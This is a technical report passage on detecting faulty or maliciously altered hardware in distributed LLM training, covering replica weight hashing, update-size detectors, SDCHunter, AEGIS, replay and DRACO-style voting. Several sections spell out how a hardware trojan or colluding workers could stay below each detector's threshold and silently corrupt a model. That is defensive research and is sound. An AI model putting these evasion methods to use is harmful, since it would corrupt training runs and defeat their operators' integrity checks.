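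The comparison needs no tolerance because every replica applies the same arithmetic to the same sum, so healthy copies match exactly, even if repeating a gradient computation would not give the same bits. A difference normally persists, so comparing less often delays detection without preventing it. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, one hash every 100 steps would lengthen training by only about 0.3%. Until the difference is detected, however, a replica with wrong weights keeps computing gradients from them, and those gradients go into the sum that all replicas use.

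Megatron-LM has an option for this check, listed in NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide*. Fixstars' *List of Megatron-LM Acceleration Options* gives its default interval as "None", so operators have to turn it on.

### Reading a mismatch

Suppose the third parameter in the four-worker example starts at 1. The table gives its value on each worker after one step.

| Tampering | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Hashes |
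|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | Agree |
| Worker 3's accelerator applies the update wrongly | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.775 | 0.900 | Differ |
| Worker 3's network card changes the finished sum on its way to worker 4 | 0.775 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.775 | Differ |
| The switch returns (0, 4, 9) to every worker | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | Agree |
| Worker 3's accelerator contributes a false gradient | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 | Agree |

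If a single replica differs from the rest, the most likely cause is an error in its own update. Elsen and colleagues also saw a case where a third of the machines shared one checksum and the rest shared another. So many machines could not have made the same mistake independently. An error during the all-gather phase had spread to the later workers in the ring.

A majority vote can pick the wrong group. If the change had happened one hop earlier, between workers 2 and 3, three of the four copies would hold the wrong value, 0.775. Hashing each segment of the weights separately gives better evidence. In the example, only the third segment differs. Its finished sum started on worker 2 and travelled to worker 3, then 4, then 1, so the change happened between workers 3 and 4. Either worker's network card or a switch between them could have caused it.

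Each replica computes its own hash, so a tampered accelerator could report a false one. If it receives the other replicas' hashes first, it can copy them. To prevent this, each worker can first publish a hash of its model hash combined with a secret random number, then reveal both once every worker has published. The workers use a similar method to choose the checksum seed. The replica that writes the saved copies of the model needs the most careful checking, because its weights become the finished model.

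Elsen and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses errors in the gradients and in the reduce-scatter phase. They expect that hardware making these errors will also make errors the check can detect. This expectation is reasonable for a worn chip, but the designer of a trojan can restrict it to errors that the check misses.

### When workers share out the weights

Storing the full weights and optimizer state on every worker takes a lot of memory, so large runs often shard them, with each worker keeping and updating only a slice. NVIDIA's distributed optimizer, whose settings appear in NVIDIA's *core.distributed.distributed data parallel config*, replaces all-reduce with reduce-scatter. Each worker gets the summed gradients for one slice, updates the weights in that slice, and sends them to the other workers.

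In the example, worker 2 finishes the third number, so it owns the third parameter. If its accelerator writes 0.775 instead of 0.900, every worker receives 0.775 and the hashes match. Without sharding, the same error would change only one copy, and the check would catch it.

Sharding also makes tampering by a network card harder to catch. Suppose worker 3's card changes the new weight on its way to worker 4. Workers 4 and 1 then hold 0.775, but only for one step, because worker 2 computes the next value from its own copy and sends it out. By then, workers 4 and 1 have computed gradients from the wrong weight, and those gradients are already in the sum. A check every 100 steps would almost always miss this, so sharded runs need to compare weights at every step.

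In fully sharded training, workers fetch each other's slices only when needed, then discard them. Elsen and colleagues point out that this makes the check impossible, because the workers no longer hold duplicate state.

Very large runs do not always shard the model across every machine. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) use a hybrid that shards the model within each replica but keeps several replicas so that one can fail without stopping the others. Every replica therefore has a copy of each slice, and the machines that hold the same slice can compare hashes of it.

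NVIDIA's optimizer has a setting for the number of copies of its state, which defaults to one copy spread over all workers. In a big cluster, a second copy takes little memory per accelerator. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the 32-bit weights and AdamW's two averages take 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 terabytes. Spread over 1,024 accelerators, each additional copy takes about 1.2 gigabytes per accelerator. Comparing two copies can detect an error but not identify which copy is wrong.

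### Drift and re-synchronisation

Once two copies have diverged, for example to 0.900 and 0.775, the gap of 0.125 remains even if every later sum is correct. A hundred random errors of that size would typically widen the gap to about 1.25, because some cancel, while a hundred deliberate errors in one direction would widen it to 12.5.

*Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows mathematically and experimentally how such errors build up until training slows or fails to converge. Its method, PAFT, periodically re-synchronises the parameters, copying them while training continues, which reduces the delay. It also adapts the interval between synchronisations to keep communication low when errors are mild. The tests included the two language models and ResNet, an image classifier.

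*Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) gives a related guarantee for networks that lose data. Periodic broadcasts of the parameters keep the drift between replicas below a fixed limit however long training lasts, because each broadcast removes the drift accumulated since the last one. However, the theory assumes independent random events, so the guarantee does not cover changes chosen by an attacker.

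Re-synchronising can spread the alteration if the reference copy is the altered one. In the example, copying worker 1's weights to every worker sets all four copies to 0.775, so the hashes agree and no longer reveal the change. Averaging the four copies instead gives 0.8375, which keeps half of the change. The adaptive interval also helps the attacker, because small changes cause little drift and so make synchronisation less frequent. An operator who uses PAFT against tampering should therefore compare and record hashes before each synchronisation, and treat any mismatch as a reason to stop.

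Some training systems let replicas drift apart by design, so their copies can't be checked by comparing exact hashes. *Agora* (2026) describes training over the internet, partly on machines supplied by outside contributors. In snapshots taken every 500 steps, the replicas typically differed from one another slightly more than the average model had changed since the previous snapshot. Spikes in this divergence had no measurable effect on the training loss. In such a system, a tampered copy could differ from the others by about as much as a model changes over hundreds of training steps and still look normal.

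### What real faulty hardware does to the loss

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examines how well the training loss reveals bad hardware. Ma, Pei and colleagues took 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for giving wrong results, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained the same model on both. They fixed the order of every operation so that any difference had to come from the fault.

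Individual numbers inside the model were sometimes wrong by factors of more than a hundred, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's size, even on the worst machine. During pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, while the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. The rate of drift was similar on most machines, regardless of how often they made errors. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault only nudges training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the weights further apart.

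Ma and colleagues could see the weights drift because they had a separate clean run for comparison. In a normal cluster, comparing weights across replicas would have missed the drift, because all the copies would have changed in the same way.

The loss did jump in some cases. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a set of reading questions, it jumped on three of the faulty machines. It recovered on two of them, but on the third the jump came near the end of training, and the resulting model got none of the test questions right, compared with 91% for the model from the healthy machine. Most of the other faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than those of a model that had seen the training data in another order.

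Because each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, the effects should be weaker in a cluster where most machines are healthy. Ma and colleagues also found that checksums on the matrix multiplications did not detect the faults reliably, and concluded that repeating the computation may be the best method.

The Megatron defaults in AMD's *Fault tolerance and elastic training* enable the check for undefined and infinite values but leave the checks for loss spikes and unusually large gradients off.

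### Gradient norm and update size

The gradient norm measures the size of the whole gradient and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the correct sum (0, 4, 4) it is 5.7, and for the altered sum (0, 4, 9) it is 9.8. Training software often clips the gradient, which means it scales the whole vector down when the norm exceeds a limit.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits during a GPU's matrix multiplications and found that clipping contains most large errors but erases the gradient if its norm is infinite, because the scaling factor becomes zero. The model is then updated using only its average of past gradients. In a data-parallel run, one faulty replica could therefore erase the gradients from all the others for that step.

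Limiting each gradient entry separately gives only partial protection. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports that, on real faulty hardware, a suitable limit reduced the harm to the model but did not prevent undefined values. It also reports that the limit could make training worse on healthy hardware.

Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector around the size of the update that the optimizer actually applies. For each group of parameters they compute the root-mean-square update, and they call the largest of these values R. The detector raises an alarm when

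ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

where ΔR is the change in R since the last step, μ is the average change during the early warm-up phase, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05 and ΔG = 1, R has to change by 20 times its usual amount. An infinite or undefined norm always raises an alarm. After an alarm, the software discards the step and computes it again.

They tested this on language models of three sizes, with faults that occurred about every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps each. The table gives the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps (lower is better).

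| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults, with detection and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Detection lengthened each step by about 1% or less and raised no false alarms in the clean runs. Without detection, each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. All the runs used a single GPU, so the detector remains untested in a cluster. Altenbernd and colleagues also switched the faults off during recomputation, which guaranteed a clean second result.

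If the gradient norm stays level or falls, ΔG is zero and the formula's threshold becomes infinite, so no finite update can exceed it. An attacker who keeps the norm from rising could therefore change the gradient's direction without raising an alarm.

### Comparing workers with one another

Software can also compare each worker with its peers at the same step. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures: the spread of the workers' losses, the spread of their gradient norms, and how closely their gradients agree in direction. The software collects the norms just before all-reduce, while each worker's gradient is still separate. In a test with eight accelerators and a one-billion-parameter model, giving the workers different random seeds widened the spread of both losses and norms. The measures therefore respond to differences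 between workers, but harmless settings could also trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues did not test faulty hardware.

The toy example shows how such measures can mislead, because both norm and direction would make worker 3's correct gradient look more suspicious than the false one. The correct gradient, (1, 1, −2), has a norm of 2.4, while the false one, (1, 1, 3), has a norm of 3.3, which is closer to the other workers' norms of between 3.6 and 4.1. The false gradient's direction is also closer to theirs. Its average cosine similarity to the other workers' gradients, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, is 0.52, compared with −0.38 for the correct gradient.

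*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares workers as one part of a larger defence. To find out which errors do lasting damage, Xia and colleagues first corrupted different parts of two small language models during training and recorded both the largest change in loss and the change that remained at the end. Errors in most parts of the forward computation caused a large jump in loss that later faded. The exception was in attention, the operation that matches each word's "query" against the "keys" of other words to decide how much to draw from each. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest final deviation. These errors changed which words the model attended to, and later updates built on that change.

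TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For other forward errors, it measures how much selected layers enlarge or shrink the data passing through them, and compares each worker's figure with the median of the others. Suppose five workers have figures of 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and a sixth has 0.30. The median of the five is 0.10, so the sixth deviates by 0.20. If a typical deviation is 0.01, the sixth worker's score is 20, which is high enough to trigger an alarm in most monitored layers. After an alarm, the software repeats the step.

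TrainSDC protects gradients differently, by multiplying them by 2¹⁵ during the backward computation and dividing them by the same number before the update. A random bit flip in one of these larger numbers is more likely to shrink it than to enlarge it enormously.

On six GPUs, the whole system lengthened training steps by 1.65% for Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76% for Qwen3-0.6B. It kept the final loss close to that of clean training, even with faults that made unprotected training diverge, and raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It was less effective at detecting errors in the forward computation. When each fault altered 100,000 numbers, it detected 86% of the faults in Llama and 78% in Qwen. When each altered only ten, it detected 43% and 41%. It caught every direct error in the queries and keys.

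Xia and colleagues ran other detectors on the same faults and measured the rise in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. When each fault altered only ten numbers, unprotected Llama training ended 4.04 points worse than clean training. A monitor for loss spikes made almost no difference, at 4.03 points, while Altenbernd and colleagues' method reduced the rise to 2.49. When each fault altered 100,000 numbers, the rise with that method was only 1.25 points, probably because the larger faults triggered more recomputation.

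### Staying below the threshold

All these experiments used accidental or random errors, but an attacker can choose more effective ones. TrainSDC's comparison with the median checks only the forward computation, so a malicious accelerator can perform that part correctly and falsify only the gradient. Multiplying gradients by 2¹⁵ does not help either, because a trojan can scale its change by the same factor.

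Two tampered workers can also suppress the alarm. To avoid false alarms, TrainSDC requires the highest score to be at least 1.5 times the second highest. If a second worker in the example also has a value of 0.30, both score about 20 and no alarm is raised, even though the median is still correct. A trojan in a shared chip design could produce this pattern.

Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose one entry of the gradient on each of four workers varies randomly from step to step by a typical amount s, and worker 3 always adds 0.1s to its own entry. No single step looks unusual. Over 10,000 steps, the additions total 1,000s, while the random variation in the sum of the four workers' entries is typically only about 200s. The real effect might be smaller, because the correct gradients would counteract the change if it increased the loss.

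Keeping a running average of each worker's gradient could help the defender detect this. After 10,000 steps, worker 3's average for that entry would differ from its peers' by nearly nine times the normal variation. The average would take as much memory on each worker as one extra gradient, and the comparison requires all workers to draw on the same mix of data. It would fail if every worker had the same trojan, because their averages would shift together.

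Recomputing a suspicious step on the same worker has a similar weakness. Both TrainSDC and the method of Altenbernd and colleagues rely on the fault not repeating exactly, which is reasonable for an intermittent error. If a trojan made the same change both times, the second result would match the first and wrongly appear to confirm it.

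## Replaying a training step on other machines to find an altered device

Repeating a suspicious step on a different machine can expose a trojan that makes the same change every time, if healthy machines give exactly the same result. Operators of large clusters already use such replays to find defective GPUs. They load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and optimizer state), run the same steps on two groups of machines, and look for the first number that differs.

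### The procedure

Suppose worker 3's accelerator again contributes (1, 1, 3) instead of (1, 1, −2). The operator suspects that something is wrong but doesn't know where. A replay would go as follows:

1. Before the run starts, the operator makes training bitwise deterministic, so that the same computation on the same inputs gives exactly the same bits every time.
2. When suspicion arises, the operator loads a checkpoint onto two groups, workers 1 and 2 and workers 3 and 4. Both groups receive the batches that workers 3 and 4 originally used.
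3. Every worker hashes its gradient. Workers 2 and 4 both compute (−3, 0, 2), so their hashes match. Worker 1 computes (1, 1, −2) and worker 3 computes (1, 1, 3), so theirs differ.
4. Either worker 1 or worker 3 could be wrong, so a spare machine repeats the computation. It also gets (1, 1, −2), which points to worker 3.
5. The operator removes worker 3, returns to a checkpoint from before the first alteration, and resumes training. Engineers can examine the removed machine later.

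Worker 3 has to receive its original batch because some faults, and some trojans, act only on particular data. The operator should also compare the replay with the gradient hash that worker 3 published during the original run. If a trojan stays inactive during the replay, worker 3 computes (1, 1, −2) and matches worker 1, but the hash it published is that of (1, 1, 3).

### What makes healthy machines disagree

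Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, which can vary on a GPU because thousands of threads run at once and some operations add each thread's result as soon as it is ready. Training software may also time several versions of an operation and choose the fastest, which can differ from run to run. To make runs repeatable, engineers switch off this automatic selection and make the threads add in a set order.

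The network also affects the order in which the workers' numbers are added. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2026) reports that a failed network card or a change in bandwidth can make NCCL switch algorithms or use a different number of channels. The same training job gave noticeably different losses on five network layouts. The paper recommends keeping the algorithm and number of channels the same, whatever the state of the network. *Purlin* (2026) describes a method that always adds the numbers in the same order and overlaps its stages to limit the delay.

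Exact replay is harder when switches sum the gradients, because it requires the same tree of additions, and the cluster may place the job on different machines each time. *In-Network Collective Operations* (2026) calls this an open research problem for floating-point numbers. Integer sums avoid the problem.

A replay has to reproduce the random choices made during training, such as the order of the shuffled data and, in some cases, which parts of the network the software switches off at each step. Using the same seed is not always enough, because the number that each GPU thread draws can depend on how the software divides the work. Donaghy and colleagues compute each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. They also keep the order of the training data the same regardless of the number of machines.

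Replaying a large job on fewer machines can introduce another difference, because the software may divide the model differently. Zheng and colleagues found that going from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than having a defective GPU among the 64 did. They therefore change only the number of replicas and keep the division of work within each replica the same.

With these restrictions, ByteDance's step time changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging took 70% less time. Keeping the change in step time this small required the company's engineers to rewrite some operations themselves. PyTorch's deterministic mode stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version, and according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

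### Finding defective GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that had given wrong results without raising an error. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts all looked normal. Synthetic tests, which run standard calculations to stress a GPU, missed more than 60% of defective devices.

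The tests missed them because the faults depended on the operation and the data. One GPU made errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When the engineers replayed the workload that had raised the alarm, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from 100% on some GPUs to one in 100 million on others. In one case, they started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of them, at different steps. A trojan designer can choose an equally narrow trigger, so passing a stress test is weak evidence that a chip is sound.

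The loss is also an unreliable sign of altered computations. In one test, Zheng and colleagues altered 10% of the values in the model's computations by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

Their system, SDCHunter, works in two phases. After a crash, a loss spike or another anomaly, it splits the replicas in half and gives both halves the same data. In large models, each replica is divided into stages on different machines, and each stage holds some of the model's layers. SDCHunter hashes the data passing between stages and compares the hashes from the two halves. This takes fewer than 100 training steps. It then removes the replica that differs, and training resumes within an hour on the remaining machines.

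In the second phase, which takes place away from the main run, SDCHunter repeats the faulty step on the suspect group and a healthy one. It hashes every intermediate result and finds the first that differs, which identifies both the GPU and the operation that went wrong. Hashing in such detail throughout the cluster would be too slow, as Zheng and colleagues' measurements show:

| Where the software computes hashes | Added running time | Coverage |
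|---|---|---|
| Communication boundaries | 4.3% | 5.65% |
| Every layer | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Every GPU operation | 683.9% | 73.8% |

Hashes at communication boundaries can still catch most defective GPUs despite their low coverage, because an error within a stage often changes what that stage sends to the next. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults, SDCHunter found 91% of the affected GPUs, after three steps on average. Monitoring the loss found 16%, after 127 steps on average.

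SDCHunter had dealt with 40 incidents in production by the time the paper was submitted. It also found every confirmed defective GPU in the production data, but a GPU that escaped every method would not be among the confirmed cases and so would not count as a miss.

### Adapting the replay to tampering

SDCHunter starts only after an anomaly, which targeted manipulation is meant to avoid. A defender would therefore have to replay randomly chosen steps even when training looks normal. Recomputing 1% of the workers' gradients on other machines would add roughly 1% to the computation. The chance of missing every altered gradient would be below 1% if a trojan altered 500 of them, but about 90% if it altered only ten. Checking every gradient before using it would mean giving each batch to several workers and voting on the results, which would take far more computation.

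A defender should also hash each worker's gradient just before all-reduce, as in the four-worker example, because the data passing between stages does not include the weight gradients. If an accelerator falsifies only its weight gradient, the hashes between stages still match in that step. The false gradient then changes the weights of every replica in that half, so at the next step the whole half differs from the other, and comparing the halves no longer shows which replica produced the false gradient.

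ByteDance has a simpler method for finding a single bad machine. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe how it replays a job on small groups, then regroups the machines and replays it again. In their example, 24 machines have numbers from 0 to 23:

- In the first replay, each group holds four consecutive machines, and the fault appears in the group 12, 13, 14 and 15.
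- In the second, each group holds every sixth machine, and the fault appears in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19.

Only machine 13 belongs to both groups. The method assumes that only one machine is bad. If 13 and 20 were both bad, the same two replays would also make 14 a suspect. The replay also uses a model with fewer layers, so a trojan that acts only on the full model might stay inactive. ByteDance tries simpler remedies first, such as replacing machines that have reported an error and undoing recent code changes. Across 19 large training jobs, only 1.23% of failures required this replay.

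### Repeating the work on the same GPU

Moving work to other machines interrupts training or takes up spare machines. Two systems published in 2026 avoid this by having each GPU check its own work.

AEGIS, which Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, first looks for signs of an error and then verifies them. For a matrix multiplication AB, it can compute the sum of each row of the result in two ways, by adding up the row's entries and by multiplying A by the row sums of B. The two answers should agree apart from rounding. Rounding to BF16 would hide most errors, so AEGIS adds up the results while the GPU still holds them in 32-bit precision. With 16-bit results, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected as reliably.

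AEGIS also uses work that GPUs already repeat. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them when computing the gradient. AEGIS computes a short fingerprint of the results each time, and any difference between the fingerprints reveals an error. When a row-sum check suggests an error, AEGIS saves the relevant inputs and repeats the calculation while the GPU is waiting for data from other machines. It reports an error only if the repeated result differs from the original.

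ByteDance used AEGIS for 35 million GPU-hours and detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. AEGIS ran the row-sum checks on only a sample of operations, which kept the slowdown in training to 0.86%. Running them on all operations slowed training by about 1.6% to 2.4% on average, depending on the type of check. Other methods found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. In a separate test on eight machines with known faults, AEGIS found all eight over ten runs each, while the manufacturer's diagnostics found two.

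SpareTrain goes further and runs every operation twice. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *SpareTrain* that this slowed training by 3% to 14% on up to 32 GPUs. The slowdown is small because SpareTrain, like AEGIS, uses the recomputation that already takes place. Park and colleagues explain in their conference poster that SpareTrain schedules most of the remaining repeats for times when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

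Both systems do the second run on the same GPU as the first. This can detect the accidental faults that ByteDance has seen, because they varied between runs. Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times and found three different wrong results, including one near zero and one infinite. They also trained a small model 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong.

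If a trojan repeats its error, SpareTrain finds two matching results and accepts them. With AEGIS, a false matrix product might fail the row-sum check, but repeating the calculation would give the same product, and AEGIS would treat the alarm as a rounding error. A defender could fix this by sending the suspicious calculation to another replica, which holds the same weights. AEGIS saves only a small part of each calculation, so this would add little traffic. The fingerprint comparison is harder to fix this way because it raises no alarm when both runs contain the same error.

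| System | What it repeats | Where the second run takes place | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDCHunter | Up to about 100 training steps | Other GPUs | After an anomaly |
| ByteDance's group replay | A smaller version of the job | Different groups of machines | After simpler remedies fail |
| AEGIS | Selected calculations | The same GPU | Throughout training |
| SpareTrain | Every operation | The same GPU | Throughout training |

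### Using a differently built device

A second GPU of the same model is enough to detect tampering with a single card, for instance during shipping or repair, but not a trojan in the chip's design. With such a trojan, both halves of the cluster would compute the same false gradient, and SDCHunter's hashes would match. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparison fails if every replica makes the same error. They then fall back on machines known to be good and on the manufacturer's diagnostics, neither of which would help if the manufacturer's design were compromised.

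The defender then needs a differently built chip, but different chips can give different bits even when both work correctly. Some round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round after each operation. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Donaghy and colleagues wrote their own versions of the basic operations to remove these differences, so anyone can replay a training step of Open-1B on an NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip and check whether the result matches the published record bit for bit.

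*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary BF16 training. The paper's own method works with MXFP4, a format that stores each number in about four bits. These numbers have so few digits that a GPU can often add their products without rounding, in which case the order of addition and the make of the chip do not affect the result. CertiSum uses a quick test to identify sums that are certain to be exact and computes the others by a slower, exact method.

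Rhyner and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got identical weights. Compared with ordinary MXFP4 training on AMD GPUs, CertiSum lengthened training steps by 11.8% to 60.5% with larger inputs and by up to 77.3% with smaller ones. This slowdown affects the whole run, even if the defender replays only 1% of it, because the original computation must also be reproducible on the other chip.

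An easier option is to replay an ordinary run on a different make of chip and allow a tolerance for rounding differences. This would expose large changes, but an attacker could keep each change within the tolerance. Even an exact comparison requires the two systems to be independent in other ways. If both run the same compromised training software, they may produce the same false gradient.

### Accelerator, network card or switch

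A replay may point to a machine when the altered device is actually its network card or a switch on its route. The operator can find the altered part by changing one part at a time and checking whether the error follows it. The table applies only if a single part is altered and it changes the gradients every time.

| Test | Altered accelerator | Altered network card | Altered switch |
|---|---|---|---|
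| Hash worker 3's gradient before it reaches the network | Differs from the hash on a sound machine | Matches | Matches |
| Exchange worker 3's network card with another machine's | Error stays with worker 3 | Error moves with the card | Error stays on the route |
| Send the traffic through another switch | Error remains | Error remains | Error disappears |

The host processor, not the suspect accelerator, should compute the hash from a copy of the gradient. If the gradient is correct but the accelerator falsifies partial sums in the ring, the network tests will also point to worker 3, because the error will remain after the operator replaces that worker's network card and the switch. If the switch aggregates gradients, the operator can also turn off that function and use ring all-reduce over the same cables. If the error disappears, the switch's addition is probably at fault.

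Because a new route can change the order of addition, the operator should use whole-number gradients for these tests or check each returned sum with a gradient checksum.

Rare errors make the results harder to interpret. If an error appears in 1% of replays, the operator needs about 300 clean replays after a swap to be 95% confident that the swap removed it. At the lowest rate Zheng and colleagues saw, the operator would need about 300 million. A trojan might also depend on its position in the network and become inactive after any swap, so the operator should put the original part back and see whether the error returns. Restarting a device can also hide a fault. One GPU in Lei and colleagues' study passed every offline test after a restart, but the same fault returned a month later.

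Existing tests cover accelerators better than networks. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta attribute 5.5% of the interruptions (37) in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs to numerical problems or silent data corruption. To find the machines responsible, they built a tool that runs the same deterministic job on individual servers and compares the results. Because each job runs on a single server, the tool does not test the network between servers. ByteDance tests that network by having neighbouring machines exchange data, but the exchange involves no addition, so it cannot reveal a switch that adds incorrectly.

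Lei and colleagues saw no silent errors caused by communication, and suggest that the network's error-detecting codes may explain this. However, AEGIS checks calculations inside the GPU and does not compare the sum from all-reduce with the gradients that went into it, so it could have missed a switch that returned a wrong sum to every worker.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Removing the altered device does not undo its effect on the model. In the earlier example, one false gradient changed the third parameter from 0.900 to 0.775. Every later step started from the wrong value, and every later checkpoint contains its effects. Training software normally restarts from the most recent checkpoint, which is sensible after a crash but could restore the altered weights after tampering.

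Replaying only the steps after an alteration will not reveal it, because a sound machine that starts from a checkpoint containing 0.775 will reproduce those steps exactly. The operator therefore has to find the first alteration and treat every checkpoint saved after it as suspect. Sound machines can load each old checkpoint, train up to the next one and compare the result with the saved version. The first mismatch shows which two checkpoints the first alteration falls between. Several groups can check different parts of the run at once, but together they have to repeat all the training since the last checkpoint known to be sound.

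If worker 3 is already the main suspect, the operator can search faster by recomputing only that worker's gradient for the first step after each checkpoint and comparing it with the hash published at the time. The earliest mismatch shows that the tampering had begun by then, but it may have begun sooner, because this search skips the steps in between. The operator still has to replay the earlier steps in full before trusting an older checkpoint.

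Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly affects the loss in 0.01% of steps would typically go unnoticed for about 10,000 steps and spoil at least ten checkpoints. A trojan designed to leave the loss unchanged could spoil all the checkpoints after its first use.

Operators therefore must keep old checkpoints, along with the code, random seeds, data order and communication settings needed to replay from them. For a model with 100 billion parameters, saving a 1.2-terabyte checkpoint every 100 steps over a run of 100,000 steps would take 1.2 petabytes of storage. To save storage, operators can keep fewer checkpoints and record a hash at every step. They can still find the exact step where a replay first differs from the original run, but each replay has to start further back.

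## Giving each batch to several workers and voting on the gradient

At every step, the operator gives each batch to several workers, compares the gradients they return, and keeps the one that most of them agree on. This vote removes a false gradient before it enters the sum. Replaying randomly chosen steps can also expose an altered accelerator, but usually only after some of its false gradients have changed the model.

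In the four-worker example, worker 3's batch could also go to two more workers. They return (1, 1, −2), worker 3 returns (1, 1, 3), and the software keeps the majority result, (1, 1, −2). All three gradients come from the same data, so any difference, however small, is an error. As long as the correct copies win every vote, the sum is exactly what it would have been without the attack. Statistical rules based on a gradient's distance from the others cannot guarantee this.

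### How many copies a vote needs

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, through fault or malice, and may coordinate with others. If f Byzantine workers return the same false gradient for a batch, outvoting them takes f + 1 correct copies, or 2f + 1 copies in total. Each batch therefore needs three copies to withstand one Byzantine worker and eleven to withstand five.

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved that no scheme can recover the exact sum from the workers' messages with less repetition. With 2f copies, for example, f workers could return one gradient and f another. The messages would look the same whichever half was correct, so no rule can tell which half to keep.

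If at most f workers are altered, an operator who can recompute a disputed gradient on a trustworthy machine needs only f + 1 copies of each batch. With one altered worker, that is two copies instead of the three needed for voting. At least one worker returns the correct gradient, so a false gradient always causes a disagreement, and the recomputation settles it. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (2025) belongs to a line of work that combines replication with local computation.

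### DRACO and the price of exact recovery

DRACO was the first of the voting schemes described here. It divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, where f is the number of Byzantine workers in the whole cluster, and gives every worker in a group the same data. The groups are this large because all the Byzantine workers might be in one group. A central server takes a majority vote in each group and adds up the winning gradients.

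Chen and colleagues also designed a version without groups. It arranges the pieces of data in a circle and has each worker compute the gradients for 2f + 1 neighbouring pieces. Each worker then sends a single weighted combination of its gradients. The weights let the server identify up to f false messages and recover the sum of the gradients from the rest. This technique, called gradient coding, was first used to compensate for slow workers.

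The table gives the average time per step, in seconds, for training ResNet-152, an image classifier, on 45 workers, five of which sent a constant vector instead of their gradients. The geometric median is a robust alternative to averaging the gradients.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
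| DRACO with voting | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

DRACO took only 2.3 times as long as averaging because the network was so slow that communication took up most of the time. The time spent computing gradients rose almost thirteenfold. In a cluster that spends most of each step computing, calculating every gradient eleven times would make training take roughly eleven times as long. Even three copies would triple the computing bill, which may rule out voting at every step for a large language model.

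DRACO reached the target accuracy in every experiment. When Byzantine workers reversed their gradients, training with the geometric median never reached 90% accuracy on a smaller image classifier, even with only one such worker in 45.

### Why the copies should match bit for bit

Exact voting requires the same bitwise determinism as replays, because only identical gradients count as votes for the same result. If three healthy GPUs each round differently, they produce three different gradients and there is no majority.

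Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, found that correct gradients always matched exactly when they computed them on CPUs, but not on GPUs. For GPUs, they treated gradients a and b as equal if

‖a − b‖ / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖) ≤ 10⁻⁵

where ‖a‖ is the norm of a. Correct copies always passed this test. Gradients from the most sophisticated attack they tried typically scored between 1 and 100, so the test separated them easily.

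A targeted change could be much smaller. In a gradient with a billion entries of similar size, the norm is about 32,000 times a typical entry, so this tolerance lets an attacker change one entry by about a third of its normal size. With 16-bit arithmetic, correct copies might differ by 0.1% of the norm, and a tolerance that wide would allow a change of about 32 times the entry's normal size. Exact matching leaves no tolerance for an attacker to exploit.

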